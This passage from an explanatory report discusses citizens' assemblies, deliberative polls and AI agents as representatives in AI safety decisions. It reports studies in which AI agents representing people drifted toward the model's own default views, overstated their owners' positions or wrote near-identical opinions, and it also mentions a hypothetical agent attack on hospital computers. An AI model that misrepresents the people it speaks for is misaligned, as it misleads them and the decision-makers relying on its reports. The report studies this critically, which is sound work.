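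Few volunteers can follow these calculations, so it helps to make the final draw visible. Flanigan, Kehne and Procaccia (2021) studied how to turn the calculated probabilities into a simple lottery. Organisers of an assembly in Michigan listed 1,000 numbered panels, some more than once, and picked one by drawing three digits from lottery machines. A volunteer who appeared on 47 of the panels could see that her chance of being chosen was 4.7%.

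### What a larger panel buys

For a simple random sample, the margin of error on a percentage is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where *p* is the share who give an answer and *n* is the number of people. In 95 out of 100 samples, the result will be within this distance of the true figure. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split:

| Members | Margin of error | Chance of having nobody from a group that is 1% of the population |
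|---|---|---|
| 40 | About 15 points | 67% |
| 60 | About 13 points | 55% |
| 150 | About 8 points | 22% |
| 500 | About 4 points | Less than 1% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. In the Korean panel, 59.5% of the 471 members wanted to finish the reactors, so the panel could report with some confidence that a majority of the kind of public it represented did too. With 60 members, the same percentage would have been compatible with public support anywhere from 47% to 72%.

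These margins are too optimistic for a real panel. They assume that everyone invited accepts, and inviting more people doesn't remove the difference between those who volunteer and those who don't. Members also influence one another. If one persuasive person wins over the other seven at a table, their eight votes are no longer eight independent pieces of evidence. Quotas help a little when the traits they cover are related to people's opinions.

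A large panel also gives each member less time to speak. If everyone gets an equal turn in a one-hour plenary session, 60 members have a minute each and 500 have about seven seconds. Five hundred people can discuss a question in small groups and answer a survey, but they can't edit a text together. This is the main practical difference between a citizens' assembly and a deliberative poll:

| | Citizens' assembly | Deliberative poll |
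|---|---|---|
| Size | Usually a few dozen to 150 or so | Usually several hundred |
| Result | Proposals in the members' own words | Percentages for and against prepared answers |
| Who writes the options | Members, within the question they receive | The organiser, before the members arrive |
| Suitable question | What must a company show before it releases a model? | Should a company wait 14 days or 60 before using a new model for research? |
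| Main weakness | The votes are a poor measure of public opinion | Members can't choose an option that nobody included |

A European Union panel on democratic resilience, which finished in November 2026, was near the upper end of the size range for an assembly. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 people from all 27 member states wrote 23 recommendations, some on information and technology, over three sessions.

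Both formats may be worth using for a risk threshold. An assembly of 60 could work out three realistic options and the arguments for each, and a deliberative poll of 500 could then choose among them. This would cost much more and take months longer, so it makes sense only for a rule that will apply to many models.

### Briefing the members

Panel members need enough information to judge the question, and whoever selects that information considerably influences their answer. A single neutral text is short and easy to follow, but its writers may not notice their own assumptions. Separate texts from opposing sides, as in Korea, show members the dispute but leave them to work out which claims are true. A reasonable compromise is a common text that people from both sides have approved, with their positions on any remaining disagreements printed next to each other.

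The Swiss assembly relied mainly on presentations. On the first day Marcel Salathé, co-director of EPFL's AI Center, explained how AI works, what data and energy it needs, and what Swiss projects exist. Two members of the national parliament, from the Centre party and the Greens, then discussed regulation and digital sovereignty. On the second day Salathé and Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++ spoke, and assembly members questioned the speakers.

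The co-director of the organising centre was therefore also the main expert. Members later recommended lasting funding for AI research, and named as examples EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build. An outsider can't tell whether they reached this conclusion on their own. In an exit survey of 39 members, they rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. It matters that the speakers seemed fair to them, but people new to a subject can't easily notice what a briefing leaves out. Members also reported a more favourable view of AI than before, though without a control group it is unclear why.

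Members can make better use of experts if they first write their questions in small groups, because otherwise the most confident people ask most of the questions. Members should also be able to request speakers the organiser did not choose. Chwalisz and colleagues think AI tools can help by sorting members' questions for the experts or turning a thick information pack into a podcast, but advise against letting a tool weigh the arguments for the members. A panel on AI safety has another reason for caution, because the company that makes the tool might have a stake in the answer. The Swiss members deliberated without AI.

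### Experts who disagree about catastrophe

Most panels hear experts who disagree, but on catastrophic AI risk the experts disagree about whether the central danger is likely. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3%. It also describes an MIT study from June 2026, in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

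These three figures are estimates of different things, but a panel that hears them in a row will probably conclude that experts are guessing. The MIT study, for example, counted losses of more than $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a very bad cyberattack might cause such losses without killing anyone. The organiser should therefore ask every expert to estimate the same harm over the same period. Experts should also explain what evidence would change their minds, and declare which companies pay them or have given them shares.

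It is better to show members how estimates are spread across a large group of experts, and to invite speakers from different parts of that range, than to invite one optimist and one pessimist, which suggests that experts are evenly divided between two extremes. The panel still will not find out who is right. Organizers should tell members on the first day, before they try to settle the argument themselves, that their task is to decide how cautious a company should be while the experts disagree.

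### Confidential test results

The Swiss members promised to keep their internal discussions confidential, but their question was general enough that they didn't need any company's secrets. A panel judging a particular model may need test results that its developer refuses to publish.

Members don't need to see the evaluation results if the panel makes its recommendation conditional. The panel could decide that a company must not release a model that gives a novice more than a stated amount of help in making a biological weapon, and leave evaluators with access to find out whether the model does. Members still have to trust the evaluators, and if the condition is vague, the evaluators make the value judgement instead of the panel.

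Alternatively, the organiser could draw five members by lot from the panel, have them sign a confidentiality agreement and let them read the results. The company would not have chosen these five, so the other members would have some reason to trust them. But if the five changed their minds after reading the results, they couldn't fully explain why. This could easily divide the panel, so a conditional recommendation is usually preferable. The five readers are more useful in a later review of whether a company ignored its own results.

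### Small groups and drafting

People talk more in small groups. The Swiss assembly split into five groups averaging eight people for its detailed work, so each member could speak for more than seven minutes in an hour. Facilitators led the process, and an exercise on the second day showed members how unequally people tend to share speaking time. Chwalisz and colleagues warn against AI moderators that enforce fixed speaking times, because a person who is upset or speaks slowly may need longer.

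An organiser has to decide whether all groups discuss the same question or each takes a different one. If five groups discuss the same question separately and reach the same conclusion, that is good evidence that no single talkative member produced it. Dividing the questions lets each group go deeper, but the rest of the panel then approves proposals it has barely discussed. The Swiss assembly used both approaches. Members identified eight clusters of issues in the first weekend. All the groups then considered which ones mattered most, and the assembly settled on five. Each group then worked alone on one issue.

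The five issues were the role of the state, access to AI and education, work, the traceability of AI output, and responsible practices. Members asked for a new federal office for AI, a label for human creations, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, an independent audit body, and a task force against cybercrime. The organisers announce 20 proposals, but their numbered list contains 19.

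None of the proposals sets a limit on the risk from a new model or a point at which a company should stop training one. The members' opening message does call for limits on AI's power to make decisions autonomously, and according to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*, 40% of respondents to the earlier questionnaire chose preventing uncontrolled AI as one of their two priorities for Swiss policy. But the assembly had a very broad subject, no particular decision to advise on, and only one day to turn its objectives into proposals.

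A narrower question would probably have produced a more usable answer. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) imagine an assembly asked whether companies may use people's data to train generative AI, and on what conditions. Nobody has held such an assembly yet, but the format would suit a safety decision. A panel could say yes or no to a release and list the conditions that would change its answer.

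Organisers also have to decide who writes the panel's proposals. If staff write them overnight, the text will be clear and consistent, but members may approve sentences they would never have chosen. Chwalisz and colleagues report a similar problem with summaries written by a language model, which practitioners compare to plastic wrap between people and their own work. They see less danger in a rough summary that a facilitator checks and the group then revises. In Switzerland, members watched the text change on a large screen as they discussed it, and the organisers published the French wording unchanged. This was slower and left some proposals clumsily worded, but it protected the organisers from accusations of rewriting them.

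### Voting and minority reports

A panel can look for a text that everyone accepts, or it can vote. Seeking consensus encourages members to deal with objections, but it also rewards vague wording and puts pressure on the last person who disagrees. A vote takes less time and shows how divided the panel is, if the organiser publishes the numbers.

The Swiss assembly held a preference vote on its issues and voted on the final day to decide which proposals to keep. The published account doesn't give the vote counts, so readers can't tell whether the tax on job losses passed by 39 to 1 or by 21 to 19. A minister who dislikes the tax could assume the vote was close.

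With 60 members, a result of 31 to 29 is almost no evidence of what the public would think. By the formula above, a majority needs at least 38 votes before it is unlikely to be due to chance in who was selected. An organiser could require 38 votes for any recommendation. But if only proposals to stop a release need 38 votes, the company could go ahead even with 37 members opposed. The rules should state in advance what happens when neither side reaches 38.

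A secret ballot is the better choice for a citizens' panel. Members may face pressure from the other people in the room, and unlike vote-holders in liquid democracy, they don't hold anyone else's vote.

Some safety questions need a numerical answer, such as how many days a company should wait before using a new model for research. Each member can write down a figure, and the organiser can report the median, which is the middle figure when the answers are put in order. Unlike an average, the median hardly changes if one member writes 10,000 days to raise the result.

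A minority report lets members who lost the vote explain why they disagreed. The decision-maker learns about objections that will come up again, and members may accept defeat more easily if their reasons are on record. However, a company could quote the minority and ignore everyone else. Minority reports still seem worth allowing in AI safety, where a minority may accept the same facts as the majority but be less willing to take risks. To keep the report manageable, the organiser could let any six of the 60 members jointly add one page.

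A panel of 60 Belgians used a looser method when it discussed AI from February to April 2024 for Belgium's presidency of the European Union. On the last day all members commented on the draft, and their comments went either into the text or into a list at the end of the report (Missions Publiques, 2024). This preserves disagreement, though readers can't see how many people shared a comment. The Swiss assembly published no minority report. Its members gave the final text an average of 10.4 out of 11 and nobody rated it negatively, so there may have been little dissent to report.

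### When the briefing goes out of date

The Swiss assembly ended in mid-November 2025, and its report came out in February 2026. Three months is quick for a public body, but it is slow compared with the pace of AI development. Anthropic alone released three models between 22 September and 9 November 2026. If a panel had met during those weeks, a briefing from its first weekend could have been wrong by the last weekend.

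Organisers can reduce the damage from outdated briefings by separating material that changes slowly from material that changes quickly. Explanations of how a language model learns, what a risk threshold is and how aviation regulators think about rare accidents will still be true next year, so members can study them at the start. The latest test results belong in a dated supplement of a few pages, which experts update shortly before the vote. Recommendations last longer if they refer to what a model can do rather than to a model by name.

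A panel can also stay available to reconsider its decisions. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how an AI model should behave, and companies would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. If new capabilities made a constitution inadequate, a government body that tests AI could call the council back and suggest amendments.

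Members of such a council would not start from nothing each time, so they could respond in weeks. But few people can commit to two years, so the volunteers would be even less typical than those in Switzerland. Members would also gradually become insiders, and the same body would prepare much of their briefing and decide when to recall them. For most safety decisions, a one-day panel reunion six months later is a cheaper precaution. The organiser can present what has changed and ask members to vote again on the affected recommendations.

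## Using AI agents as representatives

A citizens' panel gives a few dozen people time to learn about a question but excludes everyone else. AI agents could in principle represent the rest, because they can read, write and vote while those people are at work. But using AI to hear from the public covers several practices, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the others.

AI can *mediate* between people who are present by drafting a text that they accept or reject. It can *simulate* a population by answering as thousands of citizens, who never find out what the model said for them. It can also *represent* a particular person, who can read what her agent said and correct it. Most of the hope for mass participation rests on representation, although most of the good evidence is about mediation.

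### The Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, who worked in groups of about five. Each member privately wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. A voting rule used those predictions to pick the best drafts, a step that *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) calls a simulated election. The members then ranked the drafts themselves and criticised the winner, the machine revised it, and they voted again.

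The Habermas Machine also predicts members' votes, but only to decide which drafts to show them. If a prediction is wrong, they see a worse draft and can reject it.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator, with some training and a bonus for writing popular statements. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over mediators who were not professionals.

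After mediation, agreement within groups rose by about eight points on average. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a 4–1 split scores 60 points. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in 75 other groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions, so mediation seems to have an effect that reading alone does not. The mediator need not be an AI, though, because opinions converged in a similar way in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won.

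The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the critiques.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's objection that software built to maximise agreement may conflict with deliberation itself. The Habermas Machine is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement would be useful to a panel on AI safety. But a group that disagrees about whether a company should wait 14 days or 60 could also endorse a sentence about "appropriate caution", which would give the company no guidance on how long to wait.

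People may also not want an AI mediator. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. Participants responded to the idea without seeing any AI output, so they might be more willing in practice. But a panel on AI safety would be seriously biased if sceptics declined the invitation because of the AI mediator.

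### A guarantee for groups that disagree

While the Habermas Machine looks for one statement, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, produce a short list of statements that represents a divided public in proportion to its views. They also prove a formal property of the list, which is rare for a process that relies on a language model.

Suppose 100 people are to get five statements. Each statement should then stand for 20 people. The process works like this:

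1. The model writes the statement that would best satisfy some group of 20. More exactly, it makes the 20th-highest rating as high as possible.
2. The 20 people who like this statement most are matched to it and leave the pool.
3. The model repeats this for the remaining 80 people, then for 60, and so on.

The guarantee, called *balanced justified representation*, is that no group of 20 people would all rate some other statement at, say, 5 out of 6 while each is matched to a statement they rate lower than 5.

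This can be proved by looking at the round in which the first member of any such group of 20 leaves the pool. All 20 were still there when that round began, so the model could have written the statement they all rate at 5. It chose the best statement available, so everyone who left in that round, including that first member, must rate their statement at 5 or more. The promise is only certain to hold for one member of the group, so the other 19 could still end up with statements they dislike.

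It also holds only if the model writes the best possible statement every time and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. Fish and colleagues tested how far GPT-4o falls short of this. They asked 100 Americans for their views on abortion, including ratings of five example statements. When GPT-4o predicted a rating it had not seen, it was off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it put the higher one first 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

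The researchers then showed the resulting list of five statements to 100 new people and matched each person to one. Eighty-four said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one chose an answer below "well". This result is impressive even though the scale leaned towards praise. The method would suit a panel that is split over a release, because the company would see several clear positions and roughly how many people hold each. It can also handle a large public, because if opinions have some structure, the model needs to read only a random sample at each step, and the sample doesn't have to grow with the population.

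### Simulated publics

A simulation needs no participants. The researcher gives a model a profile, such as a 45-year-old woman with a vocational education from a small town, asks how she would vote, and repeats this for a whole population. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) did this with profiles from Czech panel data. The results simulated with GPT-4o models were about as far from the outcome of a parliamentary election as late opinion polls were.

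The comparison polls were taken in late summer 2021, before the election, but the models were trained long after it and may have seen the result in their training data. There is also a vast amount of text online about party choice, while very few people have written down how long they think a company should wait before using a new model for research. A simulation will still give a precise numerical answer to that question, despite having so little text to draw on.

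Simulation is more reliable when it extends real answers. In an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers chose between pairs of proposals drawn from a list of 67, which has 2,211 possible pairs, far more than anyone would answer. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reports that a random sample of the participants, with a model filling in their missing choices, gave a better estimate of the whole group's preferences than the sample alone. An organiser could use this method to decide which draft safety rules a panel should discuss. But participants never see the answers the model fills in for them, so organisers should not count those answers as votes.

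### How Habermolt works

Habermolt is a public website on which AI agents deliberate for the people who own them. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *HABERMOLT*, published a description of it in May 2026 along with data from its use. If Ana, who lent her vote to a cousin in the earlier examples of liquid democracy, joined Habermolt, she would go through these stages:

1. **Interview.** Ana's agent chats with her about her values, one question at a time.
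2. **Memory.** The agent saves whatever it judges worth keeping in a single text, which it uses in every later deliberation.
3. **Opinion.** At intervals that Ana sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which it judges its memory sufficient. It writes two to four sentences in her name. Ana can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews her about the topic.
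4. **Candidate statements.** The agent reads everyone's opinions and can propose a joint statement if it finds that an important position is missing.
5. **Ranking.** Each agent ranks all the candidate statements, and the site works out a winner.
6. **Revision.** Ana can change the memory, the opinion, the ranking or a statement her agent wrote, and the site recalculates the result. A weekly email shows her the recent action that another AI model considers most likely to misrepresent her.

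Deliberations have no rounds and do not end automatically. When an agent proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents next visit. This lets people join at any time, but for a while the result includes rankings of a statement that most agents have not considered. An official ballot on a safety rule would need a closing date and a final round of ranking.

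### Nine agents, three statements

Habermolt picks the winning statement with the *Schulze method*, a voting rule that compares the options in pairs. Suppose nine agents discuss when a company may use a new model for research. Statement A would allow it after 60 days, B would allow it once independent evaluators have finished, and C would leave the timing to the company.

- Four agents rank them A, B, C.
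- Three rank them B, C, A.
- Two rank them C, A, B.

When the agents vote on the statements in pairs, A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. So whichever statement is chosen, most of the agents would have preferred another.

The Schulze method resolves the circle by also counting indirect victories. A beats B and B beats C, so there is a path from A to C even though A loses to C directly. A path is as strong as its narrowest win, so this one, which has wins with 6 and 7 votes, has a strength of 6.

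| Pair | Strongest path for the first | Strongest path for the second | Better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A–B: 6 | B–C–A: 5 | A |
| A and C | A–B–C: 6 | C–A: 5 | A |
| B and C | B–C: 7 | C–A–B: 5 | B |

A wins because it comes out ahead of both the others. In effect, the method disregards the closest result, C's 5–4 victory over A. The method also prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, which matters on a site where any agent can add another one.

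The voting rule cannot correct a ranking that misrepresents an agent's owner. Suppose one of the four agents that ranked A first misread its owner, whose true ranking was B, C, A. With her true ranking, A's lead over B shrinks to 5–4 and C's lead over A grows to 6–3. The path from B through C to A then has a strength of 6, against 5 for A's win over B, so B should have won. A mistake by one of the nine agents has changed the result from waiting for the evaluators (B) to a fixed 60 days (A).

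### What Habermolt's records show

By the time of the report, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, or about 15 per agent. Few people write that many opinions on public affairs themselves, so the agents increase their owners' participation, but it is less clear that they express their owners' views.

Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions in each deliberation were, using software that gives two texts a higher score the more similar they are.

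| How the opinion came about | Mean similarity | Number of opinions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote it from memory | 0.745 | 766 |
| An agent that the owner ran outside Habermolt wrote it | 0.747 | 107 |
| The agent first interviewed its owner on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In the most extreme case, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote from memory in one deliberation began with "Technical safety governance is", even though nearly all of those agents had a substantial memory of their owners. In general, agents with longer memories wrote slightly more similar opinions.

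Similar opinions may be accurate, since people who join a site like this may well agree about a lot. The last row also has only 33 opinions, and people who sit through an interview on a topic may have more unusual views about it. Low and colleagues take the gap as suggestive evidence that the model's own view was replacing the person's. The repeated opening is harder to explain any other way, because 36 people would not independently start a paragraph with those words.

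The winning statements had a different weakness. Low and colleagues compared Habermolt's procedure with nine other ways of producing a joint statement, across ten deliberations. Two AI judges assessed how often each method's statement would suit an agent's owner better than a single model's plain summary. They also rated how usable the statement would be for someone drafting a policy, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means the statement gives a direction but doesn't say who must act.

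| Method | Preferred to the plain summary (judge 1, judge 2) | Usability (judge 1, judge 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's agents write and rank statements | 62%, 93% | 2.2, 1.5 |
| One model writes a statement and is told to be specific | 26%, 87% | 3.9, 2.9 |

Habermolt produced the most representative statements of any method, but they were too vague to act on. The researchers conclude that the two goals conflict, since every actor, deadline or number in a statement gives somebody a reason to reject it. That is plausible, but the two judges disagreed about the size of the trade-off. The first found that being specific greatly reduced support, and the second found that it reduced support very little. Nobody asked the owners themselves, and until someone does, a sensible organiser would let agents or people settle on the general position and then put two or three specific versions of it to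 a human vote.

### Testing whether an agent is faithful

*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging an agent by its effect on the group's decision. The agent represents a person faithfully if the decision is worth as much to the participants as it would have been had the person taken part. By this standard, the agent can express itself differently from the person, but even a small error matters if it changes the decision.

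Researchers tested AI agents as representatives using records from Habermas Machine sessions, in which 2,290 people had discussed questions and criticised draft statements. They trained models to write the critique a participant would give, replaced either one person's critique or the whole group's with the models' versions, and had the Habermas Machine revise the statement again. Another model estimated how much each participant would agree with the old and new revisions. Estimated agreement fell clearly when untrained agents wrote the critiques, but little or not at all when trained agents did.

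For example, one participant supported a tax on large fortunes but worried that rich people would leave the country. The larger trained agent's response included the same point. The smaller agent's response was generic, with only agreement with the draft and praise for its nuance, and left out the participant's concern.

The test is clever but was fairly easy to pass, because the agents had already seen the person's written opinion on the same question and only had to extend a known view by one step. Replacing a single critique also made little difference whichever agent wrote it, apparently because the machine tends to disregard outliers. A coin toss could likewise replace Ana's vote in a national referendum without changing the result, but that would not make the coin her representative. The definition guards against this by requiring a match across a range of decision procedures, but the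 experiment used only one. Replacing the whole group is therefore a more informative test, and the larger trained agents did noticeably better on it than the others.

The researchers also found that agents given a person's opinions and critiques on other questions did much better than agents given only her demographic profile. Gudiño-Rosero found something similar in Brazil, where models trained on volunteers' choices predicted their other choices better than the assumption that left-wing voters always pick Lula's proposals and right-wing voters always pick Bolsonaro's. That assumption is easy to beat, but beating it shows that the models had learned more about people than which side they were on. These models are small and old by today's standards, and newer ones may well predict better.

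Jarrett and colleagues say they built their agents for simulation and do not recommend them as substitutes for human accountability. They suggest using agents to try out a decision procedure before running it with people.

### Whose views does the agent express?

The main objection to AI representatives is that the model's own views replace the person's. This can happen even with an unbiased company and a well-made agent, because the agent's memory of a person always has gaps, and it fills them with whatever the model absorbed in training. If most agents run on similar models, they fill the gaps in the same way, so their errors add up instead of cancelling out.

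Suppose 1,000 people are evenly split on whether a company should release a model, and each has an AI agent that votes for them. For 600 people, 300 on each side, the agents have the person's views on record and vote accordingly. For the other 400, the agents guess, and the model they run on defaults to yes. The release wins by 700 to 300, but the vote would have been tied if the agents for those 400 people had abstained. Nothing in the result would look suspicious to an outsider, and every agent followed its instructions.

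Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, measured how much such defaults can affect a model's votes. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters and asked four models to vote on contested policies on their behalf. As delegates, the models predicted how each voter would vote. As trustees, they estimated which outcome would be better for that voter, with an emphasis on the long term. The share of votes that matched the model's own default answer rose from 57% as a delegate to 72% as a trustee for Claude Sonnet, and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. On average, the models' support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92% when voting on behalf of the same voters.

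On questions where experts largely agree, such as whether to cut carbon emissions, the trustees' votes moved towards the experts' view. Fulay and colleagues count this as a possible benefit. But the models' default opinions matched the experts' on all of those questions, so it is impossible to tell whether the trustees reasoned well about each voter's interests or simply repeated those defaults. Experts often have no such consensus on AI safety. The voters were also invented, so there is no true answer to compare even the delegates' votes with.

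An organiser should therefore instruct agents to act as delegates and to abstain when they don't know, but instructions are not enough. Habermolt already instructs its agents to say when a memory gives no clear signal on a topic, and it still got the 36 identical openings.

Supporters can reply that an AI representative, unlike a member of parliament, works for one person, who can read everything it says and correct it at any time. This is a good argument in principle, and Habermolt gives people the tools to do both, but they hardly use them. Of the 91 people whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only eight ever revised one. The other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked, and the records don't show which.

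The few people who did complain had good reasons. Some thought their agent had overstated their view, and changed its description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Habermolt's instructions forbid agents to hedge or present both sides. This was meant to bring out what people really think, but it may have caused the overstatement. Others found that their agent had left out a second consideration they cared about, and one person couldn't understand the opinion at all. Most of these exchanges ended with a version the person accepted. However, a correction changes only what the agent does from then on. Similar opinions it has already submitted elsewhere stay as they are, so people with more active agents have more to correct.

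Requiring people to review and correct their agent's work before it counts would work better than making correction optional. The agent could draft an opinion and a ranking, and the site could count them only after the person approved them. This would take Ana a minute per question, and most of the 2,404 opinions on Habermolt would probably never have counted under this rule. Those drawbacks seem reasonable for a decision about how much risk to accept.

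An organiser can also check the agents without relying on anyone to complain. She can ask 50 randomly chosen people the question before they see their agent's answer, then compare the two answers. If they differ for 15 of the 50 people, the error rate is about 30%, and probably between 17% and 43% (the 95% confidence interval). An error rate that high would make a close result unreliable.

### When no human has learned anything

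Even an agent that represented Ana perfectly would express only her current opinion, which is at best a first impression if the question is unfamiliar to her. The case for citizens' panels depends on people changing their minds for good reasons after hearing the evidence and each other's views.

AI mediation keeps part of the deliberative process. When Tessler and colleagues ran the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, with 200 people who resembled the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. The participants had read and criticised one another's arguments in summary form. However, they had not heard any experts, and the machine does not check facts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the machine only seeks common ground among people who are already informed, so an organiser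 would have to inform them by other means.

On Habermolt, most of the exchange happens between agents while their owners are absent. A person might read the winning statement later and reconsider, but when someone edits an opinion on the site, the edit doesn't show whether she has changed her mind or is fixing her agent's mistake. Low and colleagues leave open whether this kind of deliberation changes the people it represents.

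People who take no part also have less reason to accept a result they dislike. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tested a way to address this with 181 online workers and three policies, such as a higher minimum wage. An AI interviewed some of them for 45 minutes about their lives and views. A model then predicted each interviewee's support for each policy, and an interactive chart showed these predictions next to recordings of the interviewees explaining their experiences. Interviewees could see their own position and click to dispute it. All participants saw decisions that went against their wishes, yet those who explored the chart found the process more legitimate and understood the other side better. They were not consistently more willing to talk to people who disagreed with them. The benefit came from listening to other people, which an agent cannot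 do on someone's behalf.

If each agent read the panel's briefing on its owner's behalf and worked out what she would think after reading it, the agent would become a trustee, and its judgements would drift towards the model's own views. The owner could not easily correct it, because she doesn't know what she would think either.

A citizens' panel could test how well AI agents predict people's views after they have heard the evidence. Agents could interview the 60 members before the first session, read the same briefing and testimony, and predict each member's final vote. If the members' own answers from the first day predict the final votes just as well, the agents have added nothing by reading the evidence.

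## Checking whether the outcome is better informed

Organisers of citizens' panels usually claim that members reach a better-informed judgement than a poll would find. "Better informed" can mean four things, and a panel may achieve one without the others.

| Meaning | How to measure it | Evidence from panels on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants know more | Ask the same factual questions before and after | Moderate gains, but little comparison with people who stayed at home |
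| Their opinions change because of what they learned | Give information to some people at random and not to others | Opinions change, but the cause is unclear |
| Their reasons improve | Have independent readers score the reasons people give before and after | Very little |
| The decision turns out better | Compare the result with what another procedure would have produced | None |

Knowledge is the easiest thing to measure, but the test has to cover facts that matter to the decision. If members are judging how long a company should wait before using a new model for research, it would be more useful to test whether they know what evaluators can check during the wait. Being able to define a "hallucination", a chatbot's confident false statement, doesn't prepare them any better for that decision.

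A member who comes to favour a longer wait may have learned something from an expert, or may simply have liked the people at her table. Researchers can check whether the members who learned most also changed their minds most, but attentive people may differ from the others in many ways. Researchers get a much clearer answer by randomly assigning which members receive the information.

An organiser can assess members' reasons by asking them to write down the best argument for their view and the best one against it, before and after the panel. Readers then score the answers without knowing which were written before the panel and which after. Political scientists also score transcripts with the Discourse Quality Index, which rates how fully speakers justify their claims and how respectfully they treat opponents, but not whether they are right.

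The fourth meaning matters most and is nearly impossible to test. Mooers and colleagues could count correct votes in their delegation experiments because they knew which box held the prize, but nobody knows the correct risk threshold. If a panel accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack and the attack happens, the panel may still have judged well and been unlucky. An organiser can at least check the factual predictions members relied on, such as whether a company's safeguards would survive six months of outside testing.

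### What a control group adds

Suppose that before a panel, 40% of participants favour a 60-day wait, and afterwards 55% do. The panel may not have caused all of that 15-point rise. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers in the same month, for example, opinion may also have changed among people who didn't attend. To see how much of the rise would have happened anyway, the organiser can give both surveys to a control group of similar people who don't attend.

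| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Control group | 41% | 45% | +4 points |
| Effect of the panel | | | +11 points |

Researchers call the 11 points a *difference in differences*. The calculation assumes that the participants' figure would also have risen by four points if they had stayed at home. This is plausible here because the two groups started almost level. It would be less plausible if the participants' figure had started at 25%, or if many participants had left before the second survey. For example, if 100 people start and 20 opponents of the wait drop out, support among the rest rises from 40% to 50% even though nobody has changed their mind.

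The effect also has a margin of error, which depends on how many people changed their answers. Suppose 20% of participants switched to favouring the wait and 5% switched away from it, while 9% of controls switched towards it and 5% away. The margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of participants and controls. For each group, *v* is the share of people who switched in either direction, minus the square of the net change. This gives 0.25 − 0.15² = 0.2275 for participants and 0.14 − 0.04² = 0.1384 for controls.

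With the group sizes of real deliberative polls on AI, the margins around the invented 11-point effect would be:

| Poll | Participants | Controls | Margin | Range of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's AI Act, Colorado residents | 52 | 67 | About 16 points | −5 to 27 |
| Colorado's AI Act, national sample | 202 | 273 | About 8 points | 3 to 19 |
| Meta's 2023 forum, United States | 393 | 238 | About 7 points | 4 to 18 |
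| Meta's 2023 forum, all four countries | 1,545 | 1,108 | About 3 points | 8 to 14 |

With the Colorado group alone, an organiser could not tell a real 11-point effect from no effect. The other margins are somewhat too narrow, because the changes of people who talk to one another are not independent. To correct this, a statistician multiplies v₁ by 1 + (m − 1)r, where *m* is the size of each discussion group and *r* measures how alike its members' changes are. With groups of ten and an *r* of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.45, and the margin for the national sample grows from 8 to 9 points.

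### Meta's forum of 2023

The most fully documented deliberative poll on AI took place over a weekend in October 2023. Meta wanted to know how chatbots should treat their users. People in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals in small online video groups moderated by software, and experts answered questions each group had agreed on (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*).

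The polling firm YouGov recruited from its own online panels, whose members had signed up to answer surveys. About 5,500 people said they were interested, of whom 3,974 got an invitation to the forum and 1,502 went into the control groups. This design is sensible because everyone in both groups had volunteered. However, only 39% of those invited completed the process, compared with 74% of the controls, who only had to fill in a second survey. The participants were therefore probably keener on the subject than the controls or had more free time.

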